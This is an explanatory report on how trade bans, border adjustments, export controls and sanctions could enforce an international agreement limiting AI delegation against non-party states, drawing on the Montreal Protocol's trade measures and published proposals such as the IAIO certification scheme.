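# Trade restrictions and market-access conditions as enforcement against countries outside an AI agreement

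## What is trade enforcement, and why would an AI agreement need it?

Trade enforcement is the use of trade restrictions to uphold an international agreement. Governments use it because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it (the parties). A state that stays out (a non-party) has no duties under the treaty, even if its conduct undoes what the parties are trying to achieve. But the parties control access to their own markets, exports and banks. If they act together as a trading bloc, or coalition, they can adopt a non-party trade measure, which bans, limits or taxes trade with a state because it is outside the agreement. The best-known treaty with such a measure is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports is based on a related idea, although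 it does not depend on treaty membership.

An agreement on AI could use the same methods to defend a limit on how far firms and governments may hand human work and decisions over to machines. Unrestricted AI automation means handing production or decision-making to AI beyond what the agreement allows its parties. Most published proposals would restrict the building of powerful AI rather than delegation to it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for the capacity to halt frontier development worldwide. A limit on delegation would apply to ordinary workplaces, such as banks approving loans, factories planning production and ministries assessing benefit claims. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced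 chips in one project, so there are few places to watch, whereas delegation can happen wherever somebody has access to a capable model.

### Why states might limit delegation

A state might want such a limit even if AI systems reliably did what their operators told them to do, because people could still lose power gradually. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed broadly in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines do the work more competitively, that need ends, and with it much of the incentive to look after people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, governments that deliberate at human speed fall behind faster ones, and those who hold out eventually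 give way. The main objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the argument doesn't show how everyone could lose power. If AI systems are truthful and follow instructions, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would be warned that they were being displaced and could agree to prevent it. Power would then more probably collect in a few hands than slip away from all humans. The essay's guess is that a world in which everybody loses control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

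The objection weakens the claim of existential risk more than it weakens the case for an agreement. Most citizens would also lose out under concentrated power, and a government could limit delegation for their sake, or simply to protect jobs. The objection does affect how much enforcement an agreement would need. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats coordination as fairly easy because few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. That is plausible for building frontier models but less so for delegation, because a country far from the frontier can still let its firms replace their staff. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different doubt about gradual scenarios, that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. A treaty on delegation would be one form of that opposition, and its survival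 would depend a good deal on the states outside it.

### The holdout problem

Suppose a firm in a party state must keep humans in charge of its production and sells its product for 100. A rival in a non-party state has handed the same work to AI and sells an equally good product for 70. Buyers in the party state purchase 1,000 units a year. If they buy 400 of those units from the rival instead, the home firm loses 40,000 in sales, the buyers save 12,000, and the number of units made under human direction falls from 1,000 to 600. Although everyone in the party state has obeyed the agreement, some of the restricted activity has moved to a place without the restriction, which economists call leakage.

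Leakage also occurs in markets that the coalition does not control. When both firms export to a third country, the party's firm again charges 100 and the outsider's charges 70, and a measure at the coalition's own border does not close that gap. The gap also need not stay at 30. Governments largely set the cost disadvantage under a carbon price, but under an AI agreement it would depend on how much more human work costs than AI, and that difference would tend to widen as AI improved.

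The other effect is pressure on the parties to quit the agreement. A firm that has lost 40% of its home sales will lobby its government, and its workers probably will too. The government will notice that its country bears the cost of restraint while automation continues elsewhere. If the country leaves, its firms become low-cost rivals to those of the remaining parties, whose governments then have a stronger reason to leave too.

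Finke's work on how such agreements end suggests how quickly signatories could leave. In Finke's scenario, the NATO members and China sign a ceiling on training, while some less capable states stay out. International law allows a state to leave a treaty after certain fundamental changes of circumstances, and Finke thinks a likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories. Finke also recommends that withdrawal should take only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the signatories could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired the chips. The scenario concerns training rather than delegation, but with a short notice period, an outsider's gains could lead signatories to leave either kind of agreement within months.

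If the argument for an AI agreement is right, a non-party that replaces its own people with AI in work and government harms them first, whereas damage to the ozone layer harms every country, whoever caused it. The non-party takes market share from the parties but also suffers much of the damage, so it may have reasons of its own to join. It is doubtful that its government would see things that way, since the extra output comes before the loss of human influence.

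### Four tools

A coalition has four main tools against a non-party. They work at different points in the chain from production to payment, and the coalition needs different information to use each one.

| Tool | What the coalition does | Effect on the rival that sells at 70 | What the coalition needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Refuses entry to the product | It sells nothing in party states, and buyers there pay 100 | Whether unrestricted AI automation went into the product, unless the ban covers all goods from the non-party |
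| Border adjustment | Charges imports the cost that domestic producers bear under the rule | A charge of 30 lifts its price to 100 in party states | How large that cost is, and which imports escaped it |
| Export denial | Withholds things the non-party needs, such as AI chips or cloud computing | Its costs rise in every market, or it cannot automate at all | Who the final user is |
| Sanctions on finance or third parties | Cuts banks and firms off from payments and credit, and may penalise outsiders who deal with them | It struggles to collect payment wherever it sells | Who owns and finances the target, and who trades with it |

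The coalition can attach a market-access condition to an import ban, meaning a requirement that a foreign product, firm or state must meet before it may sell. The rival could then sell its product at any price once it had shown that humans directed the work.

A border adjustment leaves trade open and removes the price advantage. The EU's carbon charge is a working example, and other governments contest it. On 25 November 2026 a United Nations committee voted 110 to 50 to reject an amendment that Ireland said contained disputed language aimed at the charge, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

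Export denial has received more attention in AI policy than the import tools. Barnett and Scher ask how governments could use controls on specialised chips to sustain a long moratorium on dangerous AI. They also list as an open question which levers exist besides computing power and security. Restricting what an outsider may sell is one candidate. Export denial works best before the non-party has what it needs, because a state that already holds the chips and a copy of a capable model can keep using them.

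Financial sanctions have the widest reach, especially secondary sanctions, which penalize firms or states in third countries for dealing with the target. They also involve governments that had no part in the dispute.

All four tools depend on the non-party wanting to trade. Finke similarly argues that reputation would be especially valuable to a state if countries with and without advanced AI continued to gain from trading with each other, but is uncertain whether they would. A state whose automated economy supplied most of what it wanted would lose less if other countries closed their markets to it.

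### Three aims

Governments tend to cite several aims at once when they defend a trade measure. For an AI agreement, it helps to separate these aims because they require measures of different severity.

The most modest aim is to protect the agreement from leakage. In the example, a charge of 30 is enough because it makes the two products cost the same in the party state. A firm in the non-party state that kept humans in charge, and bore the cost of doing so, should not pay the charge.

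Getting a state to join takes more than a charge of 30, because the rival would still have its home market and its customers in third countries, and its government would lose little by staying out. The coalition would have to make staying out worse for that government than joining. It might ban goods that have nothing to do with AI, and it would need to lift the ban as soon as the state joined.

Punishment responds to something a state has already done, so it suits a party that has broken the agreement better than a state that never joined. Finke's scenario allows for both kinds of pressure. Finke expects signatories to press other states to sign, and separately mentions sanctions or escalation to the UN Security Council as possible responses when a signatory violates the agreement.

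A measure that serves one aim well can work against another. If the coalition exempts any foreign firm that keeps humans in charge, the measure targets leakage more accurately. But the non-party's exporters can then run one human-directed production line for the coalition and automate everything else, and their government loses little by staying outside. A ban on all the non-party's goods puts far more pressure on the government, but it also hits firms that undercut nobody. The evidence of success also differs between the aims. Market shares show whether a measure has contained leakage, but trade figures barely change when a threat persuades every state to join, because the coalition never has to carry it out.

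### A process that leaves no trace

To restrict particular goods, the coalition must be able to identify them. A customs laboratory can test a refrigerator's cooling circuit for an ozone-depleting chemical, but it cannot tell from a machine part whether an engineer or an AI system chose the design. Nor can an inspector tell from an insurance policy who or what set the premium. A trade rule about how a product was made, when the production method leaves no trace in the product, is a process rule. Trade lawyers call it a "non-product-related process and production method". The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a smaller version of this problem with products that were made using the controlled substances but did not contain them.

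Evidence would have to come from payrolls, software logs and visits to workplaces. A party can order its own firms to open their records, but it cannot order firms in a non-party state to do so, and that state's government may have strong reasons to refuse. Human control is also hard to define. An employee who approves 500 automated decisions an hour is formally in charge of each one, and an honest exporter might not know whether that counts.

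This weakness mainly affects import bans and border adjustments that single out products, because they depend on the missing information. Bans on all imports from a non-party, export denial and financial sanctions do not need it, because they apply to a state, a firm or a bank. A coalition that cannot identify the goods will therefore be tempted to use its bluntest tools, which go well beyond what is needed to prevent leakage.

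### The present position

As of early December 2026, no agreement both limits delegation to AI and backs the limit with trade measures. The measures governments have recently signed, announced or voted on are of a different kind.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 only resembles a step in that direction ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Six American companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It covers controls inside the companies, does not limit how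 their customers automate, and puts no duty on any other state.

A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and ways to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Human oversight is closely related to the question of delegation, but so far it is only an agenda item. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an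 alert.

The UN committee that voted on the carbon charge also approved a Russian draft on AI governance, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in convening countries to discuss non-military uses of AI in development, and EconoTimes reports that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected. Given this much resistance to a text about discussions, a treaty that closes markets to outsiders is a long way off. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are closer in substance to an AI agreement, because they concern a decision that states might reserve for humans. In November 2026 the states at those talks agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to limits, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

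Enforceable international restrictions on AI exist only in research so far. Barnett and Scher present their proposed restrictions within an agenda of about 400 open questions, and the designs that include trade measures, such as the proposal for an International AI Organization, have not been implemented.

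## What trade measures have been proposed for AI agreements?

The most developed plan for enforcing an AI agreement through trade is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at universities, policy institutes and Microsoft. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum safety standards for advanced AI and decide which states meet them. States that met the standards would trade freely with each other in AI and in goods made with it. They would refuse such goods from states that failed, and would not sell those states the chips that AI runs on. The plan leaves out military AI because arms control tends to be slow and often fails.

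### Certifying states

Under jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would approve a whole state's regulation instead of single firms or products. To be certified, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that its regulator could reliably enforce them. The standards that Trager and colleagues sketch are mostly licensing requirements. A developer would need a licence to build or release a model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations (the basic calculations in training), and an operator would need one to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. An operator that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.

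National regulators would inspect the firms. This would protect trade secrets, since an international inspector who learned how a company built its leading model could pass the method to a rival state. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still punish them itself.

Certifying states also puts pressure on governments, because no firm qualifies until its government does. A non-party's exporters could not avoid the rule by keeping one compliant production line for coalition customers. The drawback is that even a careful firm loses its coalition customers if its state is uncertified.

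### What members would refuse to buy and sell

The import rule covers much more than AI software. Members would bar goods made using AI from uncertified states at any point in the supply chain. They could bar a car from a carmaker in a certified state, for example, because a supplier designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified state.

Trager and colleagues word the rule in more than one way. In one version, the supply chain may involve only certified states. In another, any AI that helped develop the product must have been trained in a certified state. Suppose a factory in an uncertified state does all its planning with a model that an American company trained in the United States, which is certified. The factory's goods would fail the first test but pass the second. A customs officer could not apply either test by looking at the goods. As one way of handling products that look identical,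 Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits, which the forestry industry uses to track certified wood through each change of owner.

Members would refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified states. They could still refuse exports to certified states on other grounds, as governments already do. Members could also copy the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which prevents a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

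### Enforcement as a condition of membership

Treaty members often fail to punish outsiders because punishment is expensive and each member would rather leave it to the others. Suppose a member could save its consumers $2 billion a year by importing cheap goods from an uncertified state. Without a penalty, it would probably do so, which would weaken the ban. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, states should have to follow both trade rules to be certified. The member that allowed the imports would then lose its own certificate, and every other member would have to shut out its AI-related goods. If it sells them $50 billion of those goods a year, losing those sales would outweigh the $2 billion saving.

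They argue that this at least partly reverses the usual free-rider problem. Enforcement becomes the default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to act together to change the international rules.

The argument works only if the IAIO actually withdraws certificates from lenient members. That would be fairly easy with a small economy, but decertifying the United States or China would require every other member to cut off a major trading partner, so part of the free-rider problem would return. Under the plan, which leaves the organisation's legal form open, the states with the most advanced AI industries might have reserved places on its board, and those states would also be the hardest for the board to decertify.

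Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could follow. The agreement might then shrink to a weaker version, in which members merely ask each other to adopt the trade rules, or it might collapse. The departure of a few large markets could be enough. Mandatory enforcement probably increases this risk. Under a looser treaty, a country that depended on a departing market could quietly keep trading with it and remain a member. Under the strict version, it would have to choose between that market and the agreement, and each country that chose the market would make leaving more attractive to the next. The strict version would also be harder to launch, because it requires more of the founders.

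There is some general evidence that trade provisions help treaties achieve their aims. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. But states choose which treaties get such provisions, and they may reserve them for subjects they already agree on.

### The aviation model

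Civil aviation is the clearest precedent for the IAIO, which also borrows from shipping and from the international blacklist for money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards. It audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results, but it does not ban anyone from flying.

National governments enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries meet them. If a country falls short, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. The FAA judges the government's oversight rather than each airline, so a well-run airline can lose access because its government's inspectors are poor. China accepts a foreign crew's licences only if the country that issued them applies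 requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, and the European Union has a similar regulation. A government that wants its airlines to serve the world's largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards. Governments can also get help meeting them. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from four other countries went there to provide training.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as a sign that such a system can work. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The figures do not show how much of this improvement came from the threat of losing market access, since aircraft, navigation and training also improved greatly over those 75 years.

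The FAA can act once it has made a judgement about a country and identified which airlines belong to it, without finding a fault in a particular aircraft. Identifying the airlines is simple because each has a home state, and its aircraft have to land at an airport, where officials can inspect them or refuse them entry. But a product made with AI may contain work from a dozen countries, and a design file sent over the internet does not pass through a port of entry where officials could stop it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to adapt to it.

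Aviation also differs because the danger comes with the aircraft, so an unsafe airline that the FAA keeps out cannot crash in the United States. But an insurance policy from a company run entirely by AI might serve its buyer well. The objection is to how the company makes its decisions, and it can keep making them that way after losing its foreign customers.

States also have more reason to cooperate on air safety than on AI regulation. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests are broadly compatible in aviation but diverge somewhat in regulating AI. A government that fails an air-safety audit has its own reasons to want fewer crashes, whereas one that lets its firms automate freely to win export markets would have to give up the advantage it sought in order to comply.

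In shipping, ports may deny entry to ships from states that fall short of international standards, and even a ship from a compliant state may face inspections and delays if it deals with a non-compliant state's ports. The AI equivalent would be extra checks on a party's own firms when they buy from non-parties.

### Later proposals

Proposals since 2023 have focused on preventing anyone from training dangerously capable models, and their trade measures mainly cover chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the hardware policies in eight of these proposals. Three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chip-making equipment, and only one restricts access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

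One of the eight is a "pause button" for AI, designed to stop any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). Another is a draft treaty led by the United States and China, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out an agreement that could begin without either superpower and later draw them in. Finke writes about how an agreement should end and proposes no trade measure, but does consider what signatories should do about an outsider that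 catches up.

| Proposal | What triggers the measure | Who decides | What members restrict | Does it cover finished goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A state has no certificate | The IAIO certifies, and states enforce through their own laws | Imports made with AI from uncertified states; exports of chips, models and other AI products | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a limit on computing power | Regulators, who would revise the limit with advice from an expert panel | Chip exports, chip production and access to computing power | The trade controls apply to chips and chip-making tools |
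| Scher and colleagues | Being a non-party, for chips; reluctance to join, a violation or work towards superintelligence, for sanctions | A council that starts with the United States and China; single parties may also act | Chips and chip-making equipment; then trade, assets and visas | Only if sanctions extend to them |
| Middle-power agreement | Being a non-member; then each breach of a red line on AI research | The agreement fixes the penalties in advance | AI hardware, software and services; then trade in general | Only under a broad embargo |
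| Finke | A non-signatory gains a realistic chance of overtaking | Each signatory for itself | Nothing, though signatories may withdraw | No |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put pressure on states that stayed out, even if they did nothing dangerous. A non-party would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and it would need authorisation to buy other advanced chips. If it joined, it could buy and use AI chips under supervision. If these incentives were not enough, the parties could use economic sanctions to bring in a reluctant state. The treaty's council could also call for sanctions after any violation by a party. Sanctions would be an early step, too, when credible evidence showed that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, was developing superintelligence or was about to. If sanctions failed to stop the project, parties could turn to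 sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

Non-parties could still rent chips in party states through the cloud, as long as inspectors could check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. The commentary on the draft mentions bans on cloud access and on using the parties' AI models over the internet as further steps if the first measures prove too weak. Koopmanschap and Barten list the cloud restriction among the draft's policies, but it is only optional in the draft.

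In a separate post about states that refuse to sign, MIRI's governance team comes closer to addressing leakage. It proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, because firms there could otherwise undercut the coalition's firms by skipping the cost of safety and monitoring. It would combine the bans with rewards, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and financial help for poorer members. Such a ban would block subscriptions to a foreign AI model, but it would not obviously apply to a machine part that the model had designed.

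The middle-power agreement would also restrict imports of AI services. It sets a penalty for crossing each red line, rising from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time. Like mandatory enforcement in the IAIO, this means no country has to act first, and it spreads the target's retaliation across the whole group. The plan depends on starting early, because even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

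An agreement that cannot restrain outsiders may have to let its members leave. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no non-signatory had a realistic chance of catching up. Finke also recommends giving the parties up to five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing their limits. If they fail to agree, they would either extend the agreement by two years or end it. A trade ban attached to such a short agreement would put less pressure on outsiders, because they could wait for it to expire.

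### When the target is everyday automation

These proposals mostly leave everyday automation alone, and some explicitly protect it. Al Ramiah and colleagues include the gradual loss of human agency among the risks of AI, but the size of a training run would trigger their pause. Scher and colleagues exempt research on industrial automation as long as it does not advance general AI capabilities, and they want existing AI services to continue. They also suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because with 2025 methods training a model requires much faster connections than running one. The chips could then still answer customers' requests but could not train a new system. An agreement on delegation would have to control the running of AI systems, which this measure is meant to preserve.

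A halt to training would limit automation indirectly, by capping how capable AI systems could become, but it would not restrict how firms used the models they already had.

Denying chips to non-parties is also a weaker tool against automation, because running a model takes much less computing power than creating it, so many more firms and states can do it once they have a copy. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025), but a smaller cluster can run a capable model for one company. Satellites can reliably find only data centres that hold the equivalent of at least about 10,000 such chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

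A country automating most of its economy would need a very large number of chips. MIRI's team argues that states without them could not run the best models at a competitive cost, and that the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Chip denial could therefore slow automation across a country over several years, even if it had little immediate effect on a particular exporter. The coalition would also have to cut off cloud services and online access to models from the start, because firms can automate their work without owning any chips.

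Jurisdictional certification could be adapted more directly, with the IAIO checking whether a state enforced a limit on delegation instead of whether it licensed frontier developers. Auditors could easily confirm that a state had passed the right law, but they would need evidence from a great many workplaces to find out whether its regulator applied it. The IAIO's monitoring service for small states would have to cover ordinary employers.

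The import rule would also have to change, because a test based on where developers trained a model does not show how a factory used it. The rival that sells at 70 could buy access to a model from a party state, use it to replace its staff, and still pass the test.

An automation agreement would also have a weaker case for severe penalties. Scher and colleagues justify sanctions, and ultimately force, by arguing that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. A country outside the agreement that automates its factories takes business from its competitors and may erode its own citizens' influence, but it does not create a comparable emergency. Governments would therefore find it much harder to justify isolating a trading partner economically, and would have to rely more on selective limits on imported goods and services. Apart from the IAIO plan, these proposals give little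 detail on how such limits would work.

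## Did the Montreal Protocol's trade bans bring countries in?

The Montreal Protocol is the main precedent for limits of that kind. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals, the best known of which are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits, because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

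Countries had reasons to join besides the trade restrictions. The treaty paid poorer countries to comply, and manufacturers found substitutes faster than they had expected. An AI agreement might have neither advantage, so it matters how much the restrictions achieved by themselves.

### What the treaty restricted

The restrictions are in the treaty's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They cover the chemicals themselves, products that contain them, and products made with them that don't contain them. The parties phased the restrictions in. Some of the dates below come from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

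| Goods | Imports from non-parties | Exports to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons (gases for fighting fires) | Ban from January 1990 | Ban from January 1993 |
| Other CFCs and two solvents | Ban from August 1993 | Ban from August 1993 |
| HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses | Ban from January 2004 | Ban from January 2004 |
| Six groups of products containing the main CFCs or halons | Ban by May 1993 | No ban |
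| Products made with the main CFCs or halons but not containing them | No ban, after a feasibility study in 1993 | No ban |

The export rule was weaker at first. In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, only developing-country parties had to stop exporting to non-parties. Industrialised parties could continue, but from 1993 those exports would count against their own consumption limits. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 would normally have consumed 80. If the buyer was a non-party, the figure would be 100. The OECD explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. The parties later banned these exports.

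Annex D, the list of products containing the chemicals, took effect in May 1992, and the parties then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. It covers vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels and some ingredients of plastics. Any party that objected to the list could stay out of the ban. The ban also didn't cover equipment that was designed to use CFCs but shipped without them. According to UNEP's *Report Of The Fifth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group*, the officials drafting the list concluded that they could not restrict such equipment without changing the treaty.

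Products made with the chemicals but not containing them were much harder to deal with. The parties had promised to decide by January 1994 whether a ban was feasible, and in 1993 their expert panel reported that laboratories could detect traces in some goods, but only at great expense. In others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, there was nothing to detect. The goods also ranged widely, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The panel concluded that the cost of detecting the very small amount of chemical used for each product would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

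The parties accepted this advice. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the matter regularly. They did not even arrange to study such a ban for methyl bromide, a pesticide used on stored crops, because nobody could reliably check whether a grower or shipper had used it.

### Outsiders that complied

A non-party could avoid the bans by following the treaty's rules without joining. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if their annual meeting finds that the country fully complies with the treaty's limits and trade rules and has submitted data to prove it. Because those trade rules include the bans, an exempt country would also have to apply them to other non-parties.

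A committee of ten parties examined the data from non-parties that sought this exemption (Victor 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*). The exemption also affected national law. UNEP reported to the parties that Norway, for example, wrote it into its ban on the listed products.

Conversely, a country that had joined the protocol but not ratified an amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added. Governments therefore had to ratify each new amendment to keep trading in those chemicals. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment.

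### South Korea's electronics exports

The bans were meant to bring in more countries and to stop producers from moving to non-parties. Negotiators later disagreed about whether wide membership was the main aim or a side effect of measures against relocation.

The OECD, drawing on a 1996 study by Duncan Brack, considers South Korea perhaps the most important example of the trade provisions' effect on membership. South Korea had good reasons to stay out. Its factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also well above the financial help it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the trade provisions threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined the treaty in 1992.

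South Korea's electronics were mainly at risk from the ban on products made with CFCs, because manufacturers used the chemicals to clean circuits and no trace of them remained in the product. The parties abandoned that ban in 1993, the year after South Korea joined. If South Korea joined because it feared for its exports, the threat worked even though the parties could not have carried it out.

The trade bans may not have been decisive. South Korea also stood to gain technical help by joining, and a ten-year delay before the limits applied to it. Electronics firms were learning to do without CFCs, often at lower cost. Texas Instruments, for example, saved more than $300,000 a year by changing its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

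The ten-year delay also allowed South Korea to join without cutting consumption immediately. Its consumption rose from 11,500 tonnes in 1986 to 13,100 in 1994.

### Paying China and India to join

The bans worked less well against large countries that could make CFCs and were not persuaded by the threat to their exports. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that a country that had to import CFCs could secure its supply by joining, but China and India could supply themselves. They could also have sold CFCs to other non-parties, which might have created a rival trading bloc and made it easier to stay out. At the time, forecasters expected the two countries to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008.

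China and India made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for 1991–93, and the parties set aside another $80 million for China and India. China joined at once and India followed in 1992. The sums were small compared with the industries involved. In the United States alone, goods and services that relied on CFCs had been worth about $28 billion a year.

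The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the Fund's payments from that of the bans. It suggests that the Fund first brought in China and India, which left non-parties with few countries to trade with, and that joining was then in the interest of practically every other country. On this account, the bans had most of their effect late, after the payments had brought in the main alternative suppliers.

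The payments also gave the parties some control over countries that had joined. Developing countries had to report their initial consumption to keep their funding. Victor describes one case in which a threat to withdraw Mauritania's funding produced almost immediate results.

But the offer of money also rewarded expansion. Developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs until 1999, and they expected the Fund to pay for switching later. China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee eventually stopped paying for such projects.

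### Evidence from ratification dates

Economists have tried to measure trade's influence on joining across all countries. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. The net benefit of membership grows over time and depends on what other governments do. Each new member might make joining more attractive, for example by leaving non-parties fewer countries to trade with, or less attractive, because outsiders enjoy a healthier ozone layer without paying for it. Wagner uses ratification dates to estimate which effect was stronger, then runs the model under altered conditions to explore why.

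The first effect was stronger. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why states ratify environmental treaties, reports Wagner's finding that states' influence on each other brought ratification forward by an average of 208 days, or 12%. This implies that ratification would otherwise have taken between four and five years. Wagner attributes the effect to economic dependence and trade, the risk of losing reputation and cooperation on other issues, and a sense of fairness. Trade mattered most, accounting for an 11% reduction in the time countries took to ratify.

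Seven months is a modest gain, and the estimate concerns when countries joined, not whether any would have stayed out for good. It also measures the influence of trade ties, which could have sped up joining even without Article 4. A government might have followed its main trading partners into the protocol because its manufacturers wanted to sell the same models everywhere.

A comparison between treaties gives more direct evidence that the bans had an effect. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Eric Neumayer that covered six treaties and 175 countries. A country's level of trade was related to ratification for the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not significantly for the other three, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. This pattern would be expected if trade restrictions put pressure on countries that trade heavily, but six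 treaties are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) provides the evidence against the claim that the trade bans brought countries in. The paper treated ratification as a yes-or-no choice and tested whether countries' choices depended on each other. It found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most acted without regard to what others did. It also rejected the idea that countries stayed out to free-ride.

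The two results may both be right, because a study of whether countries ratified can miss an effect on when they ratified. But if the bans had been the main reason countries joined, the influence of trading partners should have been easier to find. Most plausibly, the bans sped up ratification, which also had other causes.

### Was compliance cheap anyway?

One of those causes may have been self-interest. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting alone. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in those cuts. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, also observes that acting alone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International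 Environmental Agreements*, instead concluded that the treaty had a real effect, after comparing the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation.

Self-interest explains the behaviour of large, rich countries better than that of small, poor ones. A small country's own CFCs made almost no difference to the ozone layer, so it gained little by cutting them. Trade or money gave it a more immediate reason to join.

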